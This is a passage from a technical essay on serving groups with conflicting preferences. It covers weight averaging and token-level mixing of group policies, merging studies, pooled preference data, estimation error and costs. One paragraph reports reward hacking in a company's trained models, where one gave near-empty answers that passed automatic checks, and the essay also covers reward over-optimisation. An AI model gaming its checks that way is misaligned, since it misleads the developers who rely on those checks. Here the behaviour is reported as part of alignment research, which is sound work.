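The KL penalty makes the simple case more realistic. Group k's regularised value is a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_k), and for small changes a KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the parameters. Its curvature depends on how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. If all the group policies stay close to the reference, this curvature is nearly the same for every group, so the sensitivities nearly match, M is close to 1, and the best coefficients are approximately the group weights. There is no reason to expect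 this if the penalty is weak or the developer measures success by reward alone.

### Why averaging weights resembles averaging logits

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Averaging several models' logits therefore has the same effect as token-level mixing, which multiplies the models' next-token probabilities, each raised to the power of its model's coefficient, and rescales the product.

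Rame and colleagues use a first-order approximation to relate averaged weights to averaged predictions. Applied to logits, the argument runs as follows. Let z(θ) be the logits after a given text, and θ₀ the shared starting point. If training moves the parameters only a little, then

z(θ_k) ≈ z(θ₀) + G · (θ_k − θ₀)

where the matrix G contains the derivatives of the logits at θ₀. The same approximation for the averaged model gives

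z(Σ λ_k · θ_k) ≈ z(θ₀) + G · Σ λ_k · (θ_k − θ₀) ≈ Σ λ_k · z(θ_k)

The last step works because the coefficients add up to one. A soup of models whose weights have moved little therefore approximates a token-level mixture, but takes only as much compute to run as one model.

The error grows with the square of how far training moves the parameters. Suppose a logit is the product of two parameters, a · b, and both start at 1. Group 1's training raises both to 1.1, and group 2's lowers both to 0.9. The two logits are 1.21 and 0.81, which average to 1.01. The averaged model has a = b = 1 and a logit of 1, so the error is 0.01. If the parameters had moved by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the error would be 0.25, which is 25 times as large for five times the movement.

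A shared starting point matters because it keeps changes to the weights small. Rame and colleagues found that averaging predictions worked better than averaging weights in image captioning, but it doubled the computation needed to run the system. When they trained twice as long for captioning and news summaries, the weight-averaged models still performed well.

Coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 make the error much larger. In a quadratic approximation with two models, the error is proportional to λ₁ · λ₂, so it is 80 times as large with coefficients of 5 and −4 as with equal ones. When Shi and colleagues used 5 and −4 to average a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, the averaged model repeated the word "Start", while token-level mixing with the same weights produced fluent text.

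As Shi and colleagues point out, averaging the weights matches token-level mixing exactly if the models differ only in a final linear layer. The logits are then W_k · h, where h is the same for every model, so averaging the matrices W_k averages the logits, however far training has moved the matrices. But the soup then also has the same weakness as token-level mixing in handling later disagreements, such as the one after the shared "The" in the medical example.

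### When no average is optimal

Shi and colleagues prove that Pareto optimality can fail. For the usual KL penalty and almost all other f-divergences, they show that some combination of network, reference policy, rewards and weights exists for which the best policy isn't among the averaged models.

The proof for the KL penalty uses a network with three possible responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Each of three reward functions gives one point to a different response and nothing to the other two. Each trained model raises the logit of its rewarded response to 1 through a hidden unit that stays at zero in the other two models. Averaging multiplies each model's weights by its coefficient λᵢ in both of the layers the signal passes through, so the averaged model's logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

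Now let the reward weights be 0, ⅓ and ⅔. The best policy has logits of t, t + ⅓ and t + ⅔ for some number t, since only the differences between logits matter. To produce them, the coefficients would have to be the square roots of these numbers. Even with t = 0, the smallest possible value, the square roots add up to about 1.39, but the coefficients must add up to 1, so no averaged model is optimal.

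The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the loss in this example is small. Setting the coefficients equal to the reward weights loses about 0.005 in regularised value, compared with 0.037 for leaving the model untrained. The failure also depends on requiring the coefficients to add up to one, since coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82 would make the logits exactly right.

The same kind of network can represent the medical example, in which the correct equal-weight mixture gives the balanced answer 79% of the time. If each group's preferences pass through a separate hidden unit, averaging cuts each group's contribution to a quarter when it should be a half, which has the same effect as doubling β. The merged model then gives the balanced answer 58% of the time, and each group's regret rises from 0.47 to 0.50. A developer could correct this by using coefficients of about 0.71 for both groups.

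Low-rank adapters can cause a similar problem, because each adapter stores two small matrices whose product is the change to a weight matrix. Averaging the small matrices separately gives a different result from averaging the products. Multiplying each adapter's pair together before merging avoids this problem.

Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which averaging two models that behave identically produces a model that behaves differently. In a transformer's attention layers, a query matrix Q and a key matrix K determine how strongly one token attends to another, and only their product affects the result. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, so the model's outputs stay the same. But if one model has Q and the other has −Q, averaging them with equal weights gives zero, and the merged layer can no longer give more attention to relevant tokens.

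They tested this on two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factual accuracy. With the original models, weight averaging and token-level mixing performed about equally well. After they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, the averaged models became noticeably worse. The reversal can't affect token-level mixing, because it uses only the models' outputs.

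Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to reverse whole matrices, so the test doesn't predict how a typical soup will behave. But it shows that even if each group's model behaves well, that is no evidence that the models can be averaged. A developer who receives models from several organisations should check that they come from the same starting weights.

### Choosing the coefficients

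The simplest choice is to set each coefficient equal to the weight of that group's reward. In the captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, this method and selecting the coefficients on separate validation data were both close to optimal. Shi and colleagues warn that the relationship between reward weights and the best coefficients can be complicated, and their results include a clear example.

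They set the coefficients equal to the reward weights in every soup. The table takes four of their models and scores each one on the equally weighted average of the three rewards:

| Coefficients: helpful / harmless / humorous | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
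| 0 / 0 / 1 | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

Equal coefficients give the lowest average reward of the four, even though the objective weights the three rewards equally. The humour model alone does best. These scores leave out the KL penalty, so part of the humour model's lead may come from moving further from the reference policy. Still, a validation search on the average reward would have chosen very different coefficients. The published comparison between soups and token-level mixing therefore doesn't show how well a tuned soup would perform. Token-level mixing might also improve with tuned weights.

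Raising the average lowers helpfulness from 0.49 to −0.11. A developer who wanted to raise the lowest score would keep the equal coefficients, because their lowest score, 0.22, is higher than that of any of the other nine mixed soups.

### Tests on summaries, images and simulated preferences

The main language experiments by Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7b, an open model from 2023, with low-rank adapters and PPO. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. They compared soups from two training runs with a series of models retrained on different weighted sums. The measure was the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, so lower is better:

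| Task | Rewarded soups | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Retraining was somewhat better on news, and soups were better on Reddit by less than 1%. This is a good result for soups, which need much less compute. However, a summary can easily be both complete and accurate, so one model can easily satisfy both rewards.

Soups did less well when the rewards conflicted. In captioning, retraining did better than soups when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a measure of word overlap that allows for synonyms. Training on METEOR had lowered scores on the other measures. In image generation, soups beat retraining when both rewards measured aesthetic quality, but results got worse after Rame and colleagues added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that soups are likely to perform worse when the rewards are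 fully opposed. Models trained for opposed rewards end up further apart, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate.

Another of their experiments trained models to locate small, medium or large objects in pictures. Training on small objects worsened results on large ones. An equal average of the three models performed about as well as the model before this training, so the gains largely cancelled out. Training one model on all three rewards did no better, which suggests that the conflict between the objectives caused the problem rather than the averaging.

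Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained models on two opposite preferences for each of three dimensions: how much expertise a response assumes, how detailed it is, and its tone. For tone, the preferences were friendly and unfriendly. GPT-4 replaced human annotators. Six training runs, one per preference, are enough to serve all eight combinations of one preference from each dimension. With ten dimensions, the method would need 20 runs instead of the 1,024 required to train each combination separately.

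But each merged model contains only one preference from each dimension. The method never averages a friendly model with an unfriendly one, because its purpose is to give each user a separate model. A developer who must serve everyone with the same model would have to average these opposites, and the experiment provides no evidence about doing so.

### Merging studies from 2026

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (July 2026), Ren, Lu and colleagues compared how well models merge after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on five tasks and merged the resulting models in pairs. The table shows how much of its original score a model lost on its own task, averaged over its merging partners. TIES is a merging method that discards small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging.

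| Task | Supervised, plain average | RL, plain average | Supervised, TIES | RL, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Code | 7.4% | 5.9% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Following instructions | 23% | 6.2% | 25% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles | 65% | 56% | 58% | 24% |
| Ranking | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean, as published | 22% | 17% | 19% | 7.1% |

The published means probably understate the difference, because the paper's table gives the average of the five supervised models' original scores as 61.5 when it is 65.1. With the corrected figure, the supervised models lost 26% under plain averaging and 23% under TIES. The puzzles account for most of the loss from averaging the RL models. Without the puzzles, the mean loss under plain averaging is about 13% for supervised models and 5% for RL models.

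The likely reason is that RL changes the parameters less, which fits the first-order argument. On mathematics, the overall size of the parameter change was 6.50 for supervised training, 2.36 for supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 for RL. Ren and colleagues conclude that training on a model's own outputs keeps the changes small. They add that RL updates shrink as the model improves and that learning from bad answers as well as good ones reduces conflicts further.

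Random parameter changes of the same size as the merge hardly affected either kind of model, so supervised models are not simply more fragile. The damage came from conflicting changes, since moving a supervised model towards a model for another task did reduce its score.

Ren and colleagues tested both PPO and GRPO, so these results are encouraging for group policies trained with either method. They didn't test DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses and so lacks the advantage of training on the model's own outputs.

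Plain averaging has another drawback when models change different parameters. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL for coding, tool use and long-term memory. Training changed 3.2% of the parameters in the coding model, and 46.2% and 54.3% in the other two. Depending on the model, 6% to 48% of the changed parameters were unchanged in both of the others.

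If only one of N models changes a parameter, averaging the models equally shrinks that change to 1/N of its size. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. When they added only one model's unique changes to the starting model, performance on that model's task improved, with almost no harm to the other tasks. When they shrank these changes to a third, much of the improvement disappeared. Their merging method therefore keeps unique changes at full strength or amplifies them, and averages only the changes that several models share. They report that it achieved the best results on nine of twelve benchmarks and a higher average than the specialised models.

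This remedy may be wrong for models trained on different groups' preferences. A coding model's changes matter mainly on coding prompts, so weakening them helps nobody. But if two groups want different answers to the same prompts, the best policy for the weighted sum of their rewards should only partly reflect what each group wants. When the logits are linear in the parameters, scaling each group's parameter changes by its weight produces exactly that policy. Keeping changes at full strength where only one group's training altered a parameter would ignore the group weights and move the model further from the reference. It would also favour groups whose training happened to make more of these changes.

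T-Tech's experience shows why developers may still prefer to train models separately. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company built for more than 200 internal applications and reported on in September. T-Tech trained one model for general quality, one for following instructions and one for function calling (using external software tools). It then merged the three with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

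Tsymboi and colleagues found that training an eight-billion-parameter model on several rewards at once improved some skills but worsened others. With rewards for instructions and function calling, the instruction-following score rose from 0.731 to 0.801, but function calling in English fell from 61.2 to 54.5. When they added the general reward, function calling recovered, but instruction following dropped to 0.687, below its starting point. One joint run was competitive, but it started from a model already trained on the general reward and used 1.7 times the budget. They report that joint training also fell short at 32 billion parameters.

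The failure lies in the training process, since no merged model can beat the true optimum of a joint objective. Each reward also had its own loophole. The instruction-following model learned to give almost empty answers that passed the automatic checks, and the function-calling model learned to call a tool whenever it was unsure. With separate runs, each loophole could be fixed on its own. Group reward models could have loopholes too, so this is a practical argument for merging policies. But the report compares complete recipes on one company's model, and its merge isn't the linear average used in rewarded soups.

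All three 2026 studies merge models for different tasks, not models for groups with opposed preferences. A good answer to a coding question doesn't require a worse answer to a medical one, so in principle one model can keep every specialist's skill, and any loss after merging is a technical fault. But when one group wants a cautious answer to a question and another wants a blunt one, even a perfect merge must serve at least one group less well than that group's own model would.

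## Data, estimation error and running costs on each route

Most methods on both routes need comparisons that the developer can attribute to a group, but real preference data often lack this information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that large datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per person to estimate individual preferences. Collecting more anonymous comparisons doesn't solve the problem.

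### What pooled comparisons can't show

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by two points, and the other 40% prefer B by four points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 54% of comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.4 points higher. In a second population, everyone prefers A by 0.14 points. A again wins 54% of comparisons, but it also has the higher average reward. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, both populations produce the same data, so no method can determine from the data which answer has the higher average reward.

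*Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that when groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't determine both the groups' sizes and their preferences, however large the sample. In its simulation, two groups had opposite preferences on five attributes, and the pooled reward model learned weights close to zero, as if nobody cared about any attribute. The model's mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled choices and 0.06 to 0.07 for the choices within each group, so a developer who checked only the pooled error would miss the failure. The paper recommends that researchers disclose who is in each group, how uncertain the within-group estimates are, the size of the identification gap, and how much the results depend on the assumed mix of groups.

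Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations in the example. A person who compares A and B twice, independently, chooses A both times with a probability of 47% in the first population and 29% in the second. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeats a developer needs to rank AI models by their average value to users. If the averages differ by at least Δ, the number needed per person and task grows only with log(1/Δ). For a simple method that estimates each person's preference and averages the estimates, the number grows with 1/Δ², because the method caps the estimates at the largest possible difference, which biases them.

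Most datasets don't contain even a few repeated answers from each person. Aiyer and Shao cite a public dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their proof also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people would probably remember their first choice and repeat it.

Another approach keeps the disagreement without identifying the groups. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe learning a set of reward functions from anonymous comparisons. For every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one response higher must match the share of annotators who prefer it. This preserves how many people prefer each response but not how strongly. The condition would be the same for both populations in the example, so it can't show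 which answer has the higher average reward.

### Training one policy directly on mixed preferences

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask when direct training methods such as DPO can find the policy that maximises the average reward across groups, minus the KL penalty. They choose the average because, under mild conditions, only weighted sums rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Rankings under max-min and Nash welfare can change with the arbitrary constant in each group's reward. The proof covers rules that combine the groups' raw scores for a response, so it doesn't rule out minimax regret, which first subtracts a constant calculated from each group's whole reward function.

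With pooled data, DPO ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative from the dataset, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136 of those.

What direct training can achieve depends on what the developer knows about the annotators:

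| Information in the data | What direct training can achieve |
|---|---|
| None about the annotators | No general way to find the best policy for the average reward |
| Which pairs of comparisons came from the same person | An approximate correction to DPO |
| A choice from every group on every pair of responses | The best policy, given enough data, but only by discarding disagreements |

A pooled win rate depends on both the average reward difference and how much that difference varies between people. The correction in the second row accounts for this variation, which can be estimated from pairs of choices by the same person.

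The method in the third row uses the odds of agreement. If group k prefers one response by Δ_k points, the odds that it chooses that response are exp(Δ_k). The odds that all K groups choose it, rather than all choosing the other one, are the product of these terms, exp(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K). The unanimous comparisons therefore give the sum of the differences, which is K times the average difference. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct loss with this guarantee must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. This can discard almost all the data. If four groups split two against two, each by two points, they all make the same choice in only about 2% of comparisons.

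An experiment tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting DPO policy's ranking of test responses agreed with the average reward 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, the experiment resampled the simulated choices for each pair until all three groups agreed, so the result doesn't reflect the loss of data from discarding pairs on which groups disagree.

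The theorem applies to training a single policy directly. A developer who trains a separate DPO policy for each group can use all of that group's comparisons. An equal-weight geometric mixture of exact group policies is then the best policy for the average reward. On the reward route, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, relabelling the comparisons with the average, and then running DPO. Either way, the developer has to train one model per group to avoid discarding the disagreements.

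### When a small group's reward is wrong

Suppose a small group's estimated reward for a response is too high by e. If the group's reward has weight w in a weighted sum, the error multiplies that response's probability by exp(w · e/β) before rescaling. On the policy route, the error multiplies the response's probability under the group's own policy by exp(e/β) before rescaling, and raising that policy to the power w gives the same factor, exp(w · e/β). In theory, a weighted sum and an exact geometric mixture are therefore equally sensitive to the error.

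Other ways of combining the groups are more or less sensitive to estimation error. Suppose the model in the medical example can also give a disclaimer with no answer. The reference policy gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time, and the disclaimer's true score is 0 for both groups. Group 1 has a weight of 0.2 and very little data, and its reward model wrongly scores the disclaimer at 3.

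| Method | Share of bare disclaimers |
|---|---|
| Group 1's own policy | 98% |
| Drawing a group at random | 20% |
| Max-min on average rewards | 13% |
| Weighted sum of rewards, or exact geometric mixture | 1.1% |
| Lowest score for each response | 0.2% |

With a correct reward model, no share would exceed 0.3%. The weighted sum limits the effect of the error because group 2's reward model still scores the disclaimer low and has most of the weight. Max-min does not use the fixed weights, and the error makes group 1 look better off than it is. The reward models give both groups an expected reward of 1.37, but group 1's true figure is 0.97.

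In practice, the error affects the two routes differently. On the policy route, group 1's training run would converge on disclaimers and rarely sample the cautious, blunt and balanced answers, so the geometric mixture would have unreliable probabilities for them. On the reward route, group 1's reward model still scores those three answers when PPO samples them. The error is easier to find on the policy route, because anyone who reads a few of group 1's answers will notice that nearly all of them are disclaimers. In a model trained on the weighted sum, only about one answer in 90 would show the problem.

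Being pessimistic about responses unlike those in the data can reduce such errors. Zhong and colleagues evaluate policies using unfavourable estimates that are still consistent with the data. If group 1 has never compared a disclaimer with anything, a pessimistic estimate would not give the disclaimer a score of 3.

A group with little data can also borrow data from other groups. For separate reward models, Mukherjee and colleagues cite an error bound proportional to 1/√N_k, where N_k is the number of comparisons from group k. A group with a hundredth as much data therefore has a bound ten times as large. This explains why MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% in their film-review test. But 20% isn't a general threshold, because the bound depends on the number of comparisons rather than the group's share. A 1% minority in a very large dataset may have enough data even when a 20%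 minority in a small one doesn't.

The SharedRep-RLHF paper gives an error bound for its shared-layer method that shrinks for every group as the total number of comparisons, N, grows. This bound can't hold for a group with almost no data, because only that group's own comparisons provide evidence about its coefficients in the shared layer. Sharing more likely removes most of the error in the layer but not the error in the coefficients.

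In the mathematics test with a 5% minority, SharedRep-RLHF won 25% of comparisons with a policy trained on the true rewards, judged by the minority's standard, while MaxMin-RLHF won 5%. But MaxMin-RLHF's minority score was higher with a 1% minority (0.24) than with 5% (0.14) or 10% (0.19). Less minority data shouldn't raise the score, so the results probably also reflect chance differences between training runs.

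### Over-optimisation

Even a good reward model overrates some responses, and training pushes the policy towards them. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether repeating RLHF prevents this. A seven-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators and defined the true reward. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons, trained a much smaller reward model and used PPO to train a policy. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200.

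Using the earlier rounds by taking the average or minimum of all the reward models' scores, or by averaging the models' weights, gave little improvement over using only the latest reward model. Training one reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. With larger reward models, taking the average or minimum score came close to that result.

These reward models came from successive rounds, not from groups, and all of them estimated the same standard, so pooling the data made sense. Pooling data from different groups would erase their disagreements. Among models that share a standard, a low minimum score suggests that another model has overrated the response, but among models that represent different groups, it can also reflect one group's genuine objection. A developer could separate estimation error from disagreement by training several reward models per group, taking a cautious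 estimate within each group, and then applying a welfare function across groups. With four groups and three models each, PPO would have to run 12 reward models on every response.

### Training runs and serving costs

Suppose a developer has four groups and wants to compare ten sets of weights before choosing one. The table counts full policy training runs separately from distillation runs. It leaves out the four reward models. The methods in every column require them if the developer uses PPO, but a policy route based on DPO can avoid them.

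| | Retraining on combined rewards | Soup | Decoding-time mixing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to compare ten weightings | 10 policy runs | 4 policy runs | 4 policy runs | 4 policy runs and 10 distillation runs |
| Policies stored after the choice | 1 | 4 and their average | 4 | 4 and the student |
| Models run per token | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Changing a weight | 1 policy run | Average again | Change a setting | 1 distillation run |
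| Adding a group | 1 policy run | 1 policy run, then average again | 1 policy run, then 5 models per token | 1 policy run and 1 distillation run |
| Removing a group | 1 policy run | Average again | 3 models per token | 1 distillation run |

Separate group policies save training runs only if the developer tries more weightings than there are groups. With one fixed weighting, retraining takes one policy run and the other methods take at least four. A developer who wants max-min welfare can also find the weights within a single run of MaxMin-RLHF. Adding a group may change the best weights for all the others, and retraining could then take another ten runs.

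The developer can avoid most of the distillation runs by using decoding-time mixing to compare the weightings, then distilling only the chosen one. This reduces the total to four policy runs and one distillation run, but the student may behave differently from the mixture the developer tested, because token-level mixing only approximates the whole-response mixture.

Distillation saves three model passes for every token that users receive. If a distillation run takes as much compute as generating 300 million tokens with one model, the savings equal that compute after users receive 100 million tokens. Decoding-time mixing therefore suits a short trial or a service with few users better than a popular product.

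Removing a group is simple if each group has a separate model. If the groups share a reward representation, the removed group's comparisons also shaped the shared layer, so the developer has to refit that layer and every remaining group's coefficients. The developer should retrain a distilled student from the reference policy, because further training on the remaining groups may not erase what the student learned from the removed one.

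With every method, the developer has to evaluate ten candidates for each of four groups, which gives 40 average rewards. If people do the judging instead of reward models, evaluation may cost more than training.

### A small set of policies

The developer can reduce the number of candidate policies by choosing them more carefully. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes PALM, an algorithm that looks for a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every weighting. It starts with a grid of weightings and trains a new policy for a weighting only if the existing policies might not be good enough for it.

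The algorithm can often check this without training, because the best attainable value is a convex function of the weights. The best value at a weighting between two others is therefore at most the corresponding weighted average of their best values. In the original medical example, the best value is 1.76 with all the weight on one group and 1.29 with equal weights, so it can't exceed 1.52 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Group 1's own policy achieves 1.32 there, so a new policy could add at most 0.20. For every weighting, at least one of the two group policies and the equal-weight mixture comes within 0.22 of the best value.

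PALM's formal guarantee allows a small relative error plus a small absolute error, and limits the number of policies to

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

where d is the number of rewards, and μ and α set the tolerances. With four rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is over 80 million policies. The experiments needed far fewer. For four attributes of helpful answers, PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five, from a grid of 14,911 weightings. That is about as many training runs as trying ten weightings by hand, but the algorithm directs them to where the existing policies might fall short. In another test, with one reward for quality and one for safety, an equal weighting gave almost the same answer to a sample prompt as putting all the weight on safety. PALM chose weights of 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a clearly different answer.

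A set of policies may include an optimal one for every weighted sum of group rewards and still lack a good max-min policy. Suppose one policy gives two groups average rewards of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives both 0.5. The first two are enough to maximise every weighted sum, but the third has the highest minimum reward.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, cover welfare functions directly. Their algorithm finds a set of policies for all power means with p ≤ 1, including max-min, Nash and utilitarian welfare. For each of these, at least one policy in the set achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible welfare. The size of the set is at most proportional to

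ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, which must be positive. This limit doesn't grow with the number of groups.

The algorithm starts with a p low enough that the power mean is almost the minimum. For four groups and α = 0.9, this is p = −13, where the power mean is at most 11% above the minimum. It then estimates how far p can rise before the current policy might achieve less than 90% of the best welfare, adds the best policy for that p, and repeats until it reaches p = 1.

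In a simulation of disaster relief, one policy achieved at least 71% of the best welfare for every p tested, two achieved 90% and four achieved 99.8%. Finding the four took 43 searches for the best policy at a given p. A version that made four searches achieved 92%. The searches chose among existing policies, so they took far less computation than 43 language-model training runs would. None of the experiments used language models. The guarantee also depends on the zero point of the rewards. If rewards range from 1 to 10, adding 10 to each lowers κ from 10 to 1.8, which makes the set look more complete although no group is better off.

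Either kind of set makes the options easier to compare, but someone still has to choose a policy from the set if one model has to serve everyone.

### What groups have to share

A group may not want to share its comparisons with the developer, for example because they reveal members' religious or political views. On the reward route, the group can keep its comparisons and send scores instead, as in the federated experiments. The developer then learns only how the group rates the responses that PPO samples.

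On the policy route, the group can train its own policy and send the finished model once. This may reveal more than sending scores would, because if the policy was trained with a KL penalty, anyone who knows the reference policy and β can use it to estimate the group's differences in reward between responses to any prompt. The model doesn't directly reveal which member made which choice.

Making a soup requires each group's weights, but other ways of merging policies don't. For token-level mixing, each group can run its policy on its own computers and send next-token probabilities, but its system has to respond for every token, and the group sees every user's prompt. If the developer picks a group at random for each prompt, that group sends only the finished answer and sees only the prompts assigned to it. Distillation requires the groups' help only during training, when they can supply sample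 answers or score the student model's answers.

Sharing a reward representation is harder to combine with privacy, because Mukherjee and colleagues fit the common layer to everyone's comparisons together. The groups with the least data have the most to gain from this layer. A small group could keep its comparisons private by downloading a layer trained on other groups' data and fitting its own coefficients locally. But that layer might lack the features that make the small group's preferences different, because it wasn't trained on the group's comparisons.
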